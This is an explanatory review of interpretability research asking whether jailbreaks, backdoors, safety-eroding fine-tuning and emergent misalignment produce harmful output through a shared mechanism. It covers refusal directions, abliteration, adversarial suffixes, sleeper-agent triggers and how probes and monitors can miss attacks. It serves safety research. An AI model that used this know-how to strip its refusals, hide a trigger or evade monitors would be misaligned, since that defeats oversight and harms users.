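# Do jailbreaks, backdoors, fine-tuning and emergent misalignment produce harmful output through the same internal mechanism?

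## The four routes and the tools used to compare them

Companies that build chat assistants on large language models train them to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. This safety training can fail in several ways. A user can word a harmful request so that the model answers it anyway (a jailbreak). Someone can plant a hidden trigger during training (a backdoor). Further training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse (safety erosion). Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can also make a model misbehave on subjects the examples didn't cover (emergent misalignment). All four lead to harmful output, but it is an open question whether they do so through the same internal states and components. Researchers study this by measuring and altering what happens inside the models.

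In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model refused and offered to help with something else.

A jailbreak prompt gets that same model to write the article by changing only the input. The weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define the attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic response to a prompt P that the model would refuse. Their attacker has a chat window and no access to the weights. They count any on-topic response as a success, however poor the article. This outcome is harmful compliance, which here means answering a harmful request that the safety-trained model would refuse.

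A backdoor changes the model's weights, but the change doesn't show in ordinary use. The usual example is the "sleeper agent". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes it as a model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden dangerous policy when the year is 2024. A backdoored Llama could refuse every request for the defamatory article during testing, then write it once a prompt contained the trigger.

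Safety erosion also changes the weights, but it affects the model's behavior on every input, so the plain request now gets the article without clever wording or a trigger. The training data need not look harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of data: explicitly harmful examples, examples with no toxic content that teach the model to put obedience first, and ordinary instruction data from users who mean no harm. Someone with access to the weights can also edit them directly, without training.

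Emergent misalignment differs from the other three routes because the user asks for nothing harmful. It follows training on a narrow set of data. Betley and colleagues (2025), who first reported the effect, used insecure code. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examine models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists malicious advice, deception and misaligned preferences on subjects unrelated to the training data. For example, a user who asks such a model what to do when bored might get a dangerous suggestion.

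"Harmful output" covers two different things, and researchers measure them differently. To test for safety erosion, Qi and colleagues give the model harmful instructions and have GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Haseeb and Tahir sample answers to a separate set of prompts and count an answer as misaligned when a judge model scores it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. A model could in principle fail one test and pass the other.

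The categories also overlap. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose emergent misalignment appears only when the prompt resembles the training data, for instance by using a code template, so it behaves much like a backdoor.

Whether the four routes share a mechanism matters for monitoring, because whoever runs a model can read its internal activity on every request. If all four put the model into one recognisable state before it produces harmful output, a single monitor could watch for that state and might even catch new attacks. If they don't, each route needs its own detector, and good results against jailbreaks wouldn't show that backdoors can be caught. Repair also depends on the mechanism, since a patch that restores a missing refusal signal will do little for a model that still has the signal and complies anyway. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026)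 ask whether three ways of altering the weights lead to the same internal failure or damage the model differently.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running vector at each token is the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, its value after layer ℓ is

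h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where the attention module reads h(ℓ−1) and the MLP block reads the stream after the attention module has added to it. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. A refusal therefore begins with an ordinary next-token choice, such as "I" followed by "cannot".

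Since the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components and measure how much each one added. An attention module consists of several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. MLP blocks process each token separately, transforming the information already there and retrieving stored facts. Qwen2.5-3B, the small model that Haseeb and Tahir use, has 36 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 576 heads.

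The chat format places a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues take their measurements at these tokens, after the model has processed the whole request but before it generates any of the reply.

Researchers mostly study directions rather than single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A direction is a vector v in the residual stream whose strength, the dot product h·v, tracks or controls some property of the model's behaviour. The best-known example is the refusal direction. Removing it stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse. The idea that a concept corresponds to a single direction is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also warn that finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others.

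### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. If θ stands for the current weights, training looks for a change Δθ that makes the target answers as likely as possible. Qi and colleagues write this as minimising

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is the user's message in example i, aᵢ the answer to imitate and sᵢ the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The formula contains no term for safety. Whatever refusal behaviour survives does so because the data happened not to disturb it.

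Many of the models in this literature were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than updating every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. For a weight matrix W, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling constant). The inner dimension that B and A share is called the rank. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix at rank 32, the setting Haseeb and Tahir chose, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. LoRA is also convenient for research because the adapter contains everything that fine-tuning changed, and removing it restores the original model.

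In reward training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method doesn't require example answers for the model to imitate.

### Reading and changing activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it runs, as opposed to its weights. Most comparisons between routes start by finding a direction in them, and the simplest method is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, A and B, average the residual stream over each set at a given layer and token position, and subtract:

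v = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

Arditi and colleagues use 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute one candidate vector per layer and position, then keep the one that works best on held-out prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also extracts a "refusal direction", but from prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. A harmful prompt that the model answers would go in the harmful set under the first method and the non-refused set under the second, so the two "refusal directions" could be different quantities. A difference in means is correlational evidence because it picks up anything that differs on average between the sets. Haseeb and Tahir concede that their misalignment direction may partly encode the content or style of the responses.

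A linear probe is a small classifier on the activations. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets w and b. If p reliably separates, say, triggered from untriggered prompts, then the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Researchers keep probes simple on purpose, since a flexible enough classifier can construct the property itself from whatever is lying around. One check is to retrain the probe on random labels and see how much accuracy survives.

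Probe results are also only correlational, since the information a probe detects may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. This hardly matters for monitoring, which only needs the information to be present, as Barez and colleagues point out in discussing probes for sleeper agents. But a probe that works on two routes does not establish that they share a mechanism, because it could be detecting either a common cause of the harmful output or a by-product of both routes.

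To get at causes, researchers have to intervene. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the opposite way. If refusals rise and fall with α, the direction has a causal influence on refusal. But strong steering may activate several features at once, or work through pathways that the model does not normally use. Steering can therefore show that a direction is able to produce harmful answers without showing whether a given jailbreak or backdoor works by moving the model's activations along that direction.

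Ablation is the reverse kind of test: researchers remove something and see what stops working. They can set a head's output to zero or to its average, or delete a set of weights. The version for directions, directional ablation, subtracts from h its component along v, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues apply this operation at every layer and every token, so the model can never represent the direction. If a behaviour then disappears, the direction was necessary for it, at least on the prompts tested.

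The same subtraction can be applied to weights. Replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − vvᵀW stops the model from writing along v, without any intervention while it runs. When v is the refusal direction, this edit is called abliteration and is a form of safety erosion, so ablation is used in this literature as an attack as well as a measuring tool.

Ablation results can mislead in two ways. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the altered vector is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and a model can start producing nonsense for that reason alone. If the behaviour survives, the model may still have been using the direction before a redundant copy elsewhere took over.

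The tools so far need somebody to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b), ĥ = W_out z

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry is a sparse feature whose direction is a column of W_out. Researchers label a feature by inspecting the texts that activate it, but the label is only correlational until someone steers or ablates along the feature's direction.

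Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept. When the original model is compared with its fine-tuned version, the autoencoder may then show a new feature where an old one has only shifted slightly. Barez and colleagues recommend treating features that seem to exist in only one of the two models as hypotheses.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test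 is more specific than ablation, which removes everything the component was carrying.

Copying an activation from one run into another gives causal evidence, and what it shows depends on the direction of the copy. Suppose a model refuses a plain request but answers a jailbroken version of it. If copying an activation from the refused run into the jailbroken run brings the refusal back, that activation is sufficient to restore it. If copying from the jailbroken run into the refused run removes the refusal, the overwritten activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results. When refusal requires two attention heads to be active together, disrupting either one breaks the refusal, but restoring only one does not bring it back. When either head can trigger refusal without the other, restoring one is enough and disrupting one has no effect, so an experimenter who ran only the disruption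 test would wrongly conclude that neither head matters.

For routes that change the weights, patching can use runs from two different models. Haseeb and Tahir give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompt and swap the outputs of individual attention heads between them. Whether patching uses one model or two, its results apply only to the prompts tested, and a head that affects the output under one jailbreak may have no effect under another.

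## What it means for two routes to share a mechanism

Suppose a jailbreak prompt and a backdoor trigger both get Llama to write the defamatory article. The claim that they work through the same mechanism could mean five different things, and each can be true while the others are false.

- Both routes move the activations in a similar direction. Say each makes the model open with a cheerful "Sure". Both then show a shift towards cheerfulness, but different heads may produce it at different depths, and removing it may stop neither attack. A detector tuned to it would flag every friendly answer to a harmless question.
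- Both use the same heads or weights. One attention head might copy a role-play cue under the jailbreak and a trigger word under the backdoor. It writes different things in the two cases, and later layers put them to different uses. Silencing the head might stop the backdoor while a backup head keeps the jailbreak going.
- An intervention that stops one also stops the other. Forcing the refusal signal up on every request would do this however the two attacks worked.
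- Both act at the same stage of processing. The jailbreak might keep information about harm from reaching the components that produce refusal, while the backdoor cancels the refusal signal just after it forms. Both interfere between recognition and refusal, but with different parts, and repairing one fault leaves the other in place.
- One detector catches both. Two unrelated detectors joined by "or" would count.

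A real common mechanism would tend to produce all five, which is why it is easy to slide from one to another.

### A model with three coordinates

A toy model shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Its state consists of three numbers, which measure how strongly it represents the request as harmful, how strongly it tends to refuse, and how far it has adopted a malicious persona.

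| Case | Harm recognised | Refusal | Persona | Harm minus refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question, original model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful request, refused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak that hides the harm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Jailbreak that blocks refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Harmless question, emergently misaligned model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A monitor that flags requests the model represents as harmful but isn't about to refuse (harm minus refusal above 0.5) catches only the jailbreak that blocks refusal. It misses the hiding jailbreak because the model barely represents the harm, which leaves almost no gap between harm and refusal. It also misses the misaligned model, because the requests in that case aren't harmful.

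By other measures the two jailbreaks look closely related. Compared with the refused request, hiding the harm shifts the state by (−0.8, −0.9, 0) and blocking refusal shifts it by (0, −0.9, 0). These shifts point in fairly similar directions, and setting refusal back to 1 stops both attacks. But if refusal normally follows from recognised harm, setting harm back to 1 stops only the attack that hides the harm. It has no effect on the attack that blocks refusal, because harm was already at 1 there.

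Other monitors do better or worse for reasons unrelated to shared mechanisms. Flagging low refusal catches all three harmful cases but also flags every harmless question. Adding "or persona above 0.5" to the original rule catches both the blocking jailbreak and the misaligned model, even though they share no mechanism. The hiding jailbreak remains hard to catch because (0.2, 0.1, 0) is close to (0, 0, 0), and many innocent questions about medicines or locks would have similar values. The toy example also assumes that harm and refusal are separate signals, which has to be tested in real models.

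Averages can hide this kind of gap. Researchers usually score a detector by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance level. If nine in ten test attacks block refusal and the rest hide the harm, a detector that ranks the first kind perfectly and the second no better than chance still has a pooled AUROC of 0.95.

### How close is a similar direction?

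The standard measure for two directions u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two shifts is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two jailbreak shifts in the toy model have a cosine of 0.75.

In high dimensions, random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for Llama 3 8B's residual stream, where d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.2 is nearly 13 standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to arise by chance. The resemblance is still weak, because only 0.2², or 4%, of each vector's squared length lies along the other vector, and the remaining 96% is perpendicular to it.

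A cosine of 0.2 is "very unlikely" by chance only if activations spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, and they don't. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ran 200 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 60 dimensions held nearly all the variation. Cosines between random vectors confined to 60 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.13, so 0.2 is unremarkable. Sixty is probably too low, since 200 prompts can't reveal more than 199 dimensions and the count depends on a cutoff. A safer baseline is to measure the cosines between the direction of interest and directions extracted from the same model for contrasts unrelated to safety, such as formal against casual requests.

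The starting point for each shift matters just as much. In the toy model, the shift for the emergently misaligned case is (0, 0, 1) when measured from the original model's answer to the same harmless question, and it has a cosine of 0 with both jailbreak shifts. When measured from the refused harmful request, the shift is (−1, −1, 1), and its cosine with the hiding jailbreak's shift is 0.82. The two look similar only because the second measurement subtracts a harmful request from a case that never involved one.

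### Comparing whole representations

Researchers can also compare how two models arrange a whole set of inputs. They run the same n prompts through both and stack the activations from one layer of each into matrices X and Y, with a row per prompt and the column averages subtracted. XXᵀ then lists how similar each pair of prompts is inside one model, and YYᵀ does the same for the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks, compares the two lists. Its linear version is

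CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, follows the same plan but typically fills each matrix with distances between prompts and then correlates the two matrices.

CKA doesn't change when one set of activations is rotated as a whole. It was designed this way because two networks trained separately need not use the same axes. But if fine-tuning rotated every activation in the same way, CKA between the original and fine-tuned models would be 1, even though the refusal direction had changed and a probe built on the original model would fail.

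The reverse can also happen, with CKA changing a lot while classification barely changes. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) moved one group of an image classifier's activations far away in a direction that didn't affect classification. CKA fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network with 85.9% accuracy so that its layers all looked alike, or all looked different, under CKA. Accuracy was about 85.4% either way.

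CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, so it can miss a small change that greatly affects behaviour. According to a survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), CKA still indicated high similarity after the removal of some components had cut a model's accuracy by more than 15 percent. Abliteration removes one direction out of thousands, so CKA could remain high even if the model no longer refused at all. But *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found linear CKA among the better measures for telling trained vision models from untrained ones and for tracking their behaviour.

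The worst problem for comparing routes is that the inputs alone can make two models look similar. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) scrambled an image network with random noise in two different ways and compared the first layers of the results. The two scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99, while a pretrained network and its own fine-tuned version scored only 0.95. The scrambled networks scored so high because similar input images were still similar after one layer, whatever the weights were. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each similarity matrix that was predictable from the input similarities, the scrambled pair's score dropped to 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair's to 0.72.

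In language models, early layers look alike when the prompts are alike, and late layers look alike when the answers are, because two models writing the same text must favour the same next words. Late-layer similarity between a jailbroken model and a backdoored one is therefore weak evidence by itself that they share a mechanism. One control is to feed the same text to the original, safe model as though it had written it. If its late layers look just as similar to those of the other two, the wording explains the match. Measuring at the last token before the reply avoids the influence of the answer's wording, but not of the prompt's.

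Kabir and Tiganj compare each altered model with the original on the same harmful prompts, so part of any high similarity score comes from the shared origin and prompts. The differences between the models' scores are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Kabir and Tiganj call CKA and RSA descriptive diagnostics that can't establish whether safety representations survived.

### Sharing parts

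The usual measure of overlap between two sets of heads or weights is the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of three emergently misaligned models by how much each head moved the original model towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five in every model, which gives a Jaccard index of 3/7, or 0.43, for each pair of models. Two random sets of five would share 0.07 heads on average.

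Showing that two sets of components overlap more than random sets is a weak test, because some components matter for almost every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the components behind six ordinary tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. With one widely used method, the sets for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The sets that two different methods found for the same task overlapped less, at 0.23. Silencing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than silencing another task's set. Much of the overlap consisted of MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs.

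Li and Subramani found the opposite when they searched for single neurons. Silencing a task's own neurons hurt performance on it 29.4 points more than silencing another task's, so the sets were specific to their tasks. But for a typical example, the neurons that recurred across the task made up only 3.9% of those that mattered, compared with 88.6% for whole components. Almost any two routes to harmful output would therefore share components, while even two addition problems share few of the neurons that matter. Anyone who claims that two routes share parts has to state the resolution and the search method, and include unrelated tasks as a comparison.

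Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the shared heads do the same job. They copied the three heads' outputs from one misaligned model into another and measured how strongly the recipient preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. On average, the copied outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching locations alone. But the test compares three versions of one route, all trained from the same original model, so it isn't evidence about jailbreaks or backdoors.

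### What interventions can establish

A cross-route ablation removes the parts that matter for one route and measures how far harmful output falls on both. Equal falls could mean that the routes share those parts, or that the removal damaged the model so badly that nothing works, or that it made the model refuse everything. The experiment therefore needs harmless requests and an unrelated task as controls. In the toy model, adding 1 to refusal stops both jailbreaks and the misaligned answer, but the model also refuses the harmless question.

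Steering is weaker evidence still. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an unused pathway can mislead an experimenter, with a network of three hidden units. It takes a number x, sets the units to (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so y always equals x. Only the third unit does any work. The first varies with x but has no influence on the output, and the second would influence the output but is always 0.

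When the network runs on 1, its units are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the value from a run on 3, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 3. By the usual standard, this would count as showing that the network stores x in the first two units, even though neither plays a part in its normal calculation. The first unit differs between the runs, and the patch carries that difference into the second. Steering doesn't even need the first unit, because adding any amount to the second changes the output directly.

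Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must choose between two names. Patching one direction inside an MLP block removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole block slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. A direction the model really used should have kept most of its strength. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, going from 140.7% to 127.5%. Refusal directions come from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely.

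Many directions may also steer equally well. If the later layers respond to v but are unaffected by another vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect even though they can point in quite different directions. A low cosine between two routes might therefore reflect parts of the vectors that do nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted steering vectors for traits such as politeness in two ways and got cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts scored much the same. Their evidence that the difference doesn't affect the model is weaker. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved the raw output scores for formality by 41 units, compared with 44 for the steering vector alone. The perpendicular vector therefore changed the model's output scores in a way that the classifiers rating the text did not detect.

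To link a steering direction to an actual attack, researchers have to show that the attack moves activations along that direction and that undoing this movement restores refusal. To link the direction to two routes, they have to show both results for each route.

Failed transfer is just as easy to overinterpret. In the toy model, a probe built from the difference between the refused request and the hiding jailbreak has the direction (0.8, 0.9, 0). The refused request scores 1.7 and the hiding jailbreak 0.25, so the midpoint is 0.975. The blocking jailbreak scores 0.89, only just on the correct side, and with a little noise the probe would miss many such attacks. It would miss them even though refusal is at 0.1 in both jailbreaks, because the probe also measures harm, which happened to fall along with refusal in its training data.

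Even a real direction can be unreliable for simpler reasons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less reliably when the individual training examples point in inconsistent directions, or when the two classes overlap along the line between their averages. Researchers can check for both problems before trying the vector on a second route. It also helps to train a new probe on the second route and another on both routes together. If the joint probe does well on each route, the routes share a readable signal that the original probe missed.

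### Are complying and volunteering harm the same behaviour?

A model that complies with a harmful request is, if anything, too obedient, while an emergently misaligned model acts against the user's interests. Both might produce the same dangerous sentence, but the decisions behind it seem quite different.

A missing refusal signal can explain why a model complies with harmful requests, but it can't easily explain why a model volunteers harm in reply to a harmless question, which wouldn't be expected to trigger a refusal anyway. In the toy model, deleting the refusal coordinate leaves the harmless question at (0, 0, 0), so something else has to select a dangerous answer over the ordinary ones. A malicious persona could still cause both behaviours, because a model that has taken one on might also be willing to answer harmful requests.

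To test this, experimenters need to give every model both harmful requests and harmless questions. Suppose an abliterated model complies with harmful requests but answers harmless questions sensibly, while a misaligned model refuses harmful requests but gives harmful answers to harmless questions. These are two different behaviours, and there is no reason to expect them to share a mechanism. If a misaligned model shows both behaviours, its training data might still have taught it each one separately. Removing the persona direction would help show whether they share a mechanism, provided the experimenters then measure both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it volunteers harm.

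## How models recognise a harmful request and refuse it

The refusal direction, a single vector in the residual stream, is the leading candidate for a mechanism common to all four routes. Removing it makes many chat models answer requests they would normally refuse, so jailbreaks, backdoors and further training may all work by weakening it. Whether they do depends partly on what the vector represents and on whether a model has other ways to refuse.

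### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues searched for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They had one candidate vector for each pairing of a layer with a template token after the request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

To choose among the candidates, they tried each one on 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless instructions. Writing out full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they looked only at the first token of the reply. Llama 3's refusals typically begin with the "I" of "I cannot", so the probability P of that token is a rough estimate of the probability of refusing. The score is its log-odds:

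refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

The selected vector is the one whose ablation most lowers the average score on harmful instructions, among those that meet three conditions. Adding the vector must raise the average score on harmless instructions above zero, which means the model is more likely than not to refuse. Ablating it must barely change the model's predictions on harmless instructions. It must also come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector from the last few layers might work just by stopping the model from writing the word "I".

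In Llama 3 8B, the best vector came from layer 12, at the token that closes the user's turn. Ablating it lowered the average score on harmful instructions to −9.7, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 0.006%. Adding it raised the score on harmless instructions to 7.7, a probability of more than 99.9%. Adding the vector had a weaker effect in Llama 3 70B, where the score on harmless instructions reached only 0.13, or 53%. The best layer ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters of the way through the network, depending on the model.

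Adding the vector can make a model refuse harmless requests. With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

To compare ablation with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues built it into the models' weights and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer from each of four models.

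| Model | Unedited | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. With that prompt, the edited 70B model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests, even though it could no longer write along its refusal direction. The same prompt lowered the edited Qwen 7B's rate only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5%. So Llama 2 can apparently withhold harmful answers in some other way when instructed to, and the direction is necessary for refusal only under some conditions.

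### How an adversarial suffix lowers the signal

The best early evidence that a jailbreak works through the refusal direction comes from an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that a search algorithm tuned to get harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The unchanged instructions produced activations that pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and adding the random suffix hardly changed this. Adding the adversarial suffix made the activations look much like those for harmless requests.

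The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction, where the harmful words are. When the adversarial suffix was present, their attention moved to the suffix and they wrote far less along that direction. The suffix seems to work by drawing attention away from the part of the prompt that would have triggered a refusal.

This was one suffix on one small model. The experiment also didn't test whether putting the signal back restores refusal.

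### More than one direction

A difference in means yields one vector per layer and position, so it can't reveal whether other vectors would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched differently. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests as they were. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ for which every combination

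r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. A region like this is a cone. In two dimensions it is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew.

A model can have a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions even if it has only one rule for refusing. Suppose it refuses whenever two numbers in its residual stream add up to more than 4, and a harmful request sets them to (3, 3). Removing the first number leaves (0, 3), removing the second leaves (3, 0), and removing the diagonal direction between them leaves (0, 0). Each of these pairs adds up to less than 4, so the model doesn't refuse. Removing any other direction between the two positive axes also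 brings the sum below 4. Adding 5 units along any of these directions to a harmless request at (0, 0) makes the model refuse.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers can compute one from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, so they applied a stricter test. They searched for pairs in which removing either direction leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions in each model, each less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more produced more than removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

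Prompt suffixes trained to suppress one of these directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. This makes it less likely that the direction is an unused pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described. But the training also rewarded suffixes for making the reply open affirmatively, which may be why they worked.

Independent directions are good evidence that several signals feed into refusal. They are weaker evidence that a model has several separate mechanisms for refusing, since the two numbers in the example above are independent but are still added into one sum. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained all their directions on the same target texts, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Even so, having several inputs is enough to make monitoring harder, because two jailbreaks could weaken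 different inputs, and a monitor that tracks only one direction would miss the other attack.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11 directions, each from a different kind of request, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Estimates of the same direction from different prompts had average cosines of about 0.96 or higher, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds.

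Steering along these directions had similar effects. At the highest strength, each of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of benign ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as the same control over whether the model refuses, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how it refuses. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model replied that it had no body when steered along the direction for unsupported requests, and that it didn't understand when steered along the direction for incomplete questions.

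However, differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. At a lower steering strength, Gemma refused 38% to 82% of benign requests, depending on the direction, and 91% to 99% of harmful ones. Some directions may just need more strength to have the same effect. In Qwen 7B, steering with the direction for incomplete questions did not change the refusal rate for harmful requests, which stayed at 50%.

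The directions differ more in their effects when removed. Joad and colleagues found that removing any single direction from Llama 3 8B stopped it from declining 14% to 39% of the requests it normally declined. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal raised this to 69.5%. In Gemma, the figures were 14% for the most effective single direction and 81% for the mixed one. This suggests that many kinds of refusal share a component that no single kind isolates well. But the mixed direction was also built with a different set of benign prompts, which may partly explain its larger effect. For reasons that aren't clear, the figures for single directions are also much lower than Arditi and colleagues' results would suggest, even though about a third of the test requests had nothing to do with safety.

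The 11 refusal directions may steer the model similarly because they are different mixtures of largely the same sparse features. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. At layer 20, 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. The other features in the top 1,000 appeared in only some of the lists, and some matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

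The number is an uncertain estimate of the size of that core. A list of 1,000 probably includes many features that barely separate the two groups, and Joad and colleagues needed only ten per kind for steering. Most of the kinds also shared a pool of benign prompts, which would make their lists more similar. A comparison with a behaviour unrelated to refusal would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

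### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers usually extract a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The two sets differ in both harmfulness and the model's response, so the resulting vector could represent either. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger.

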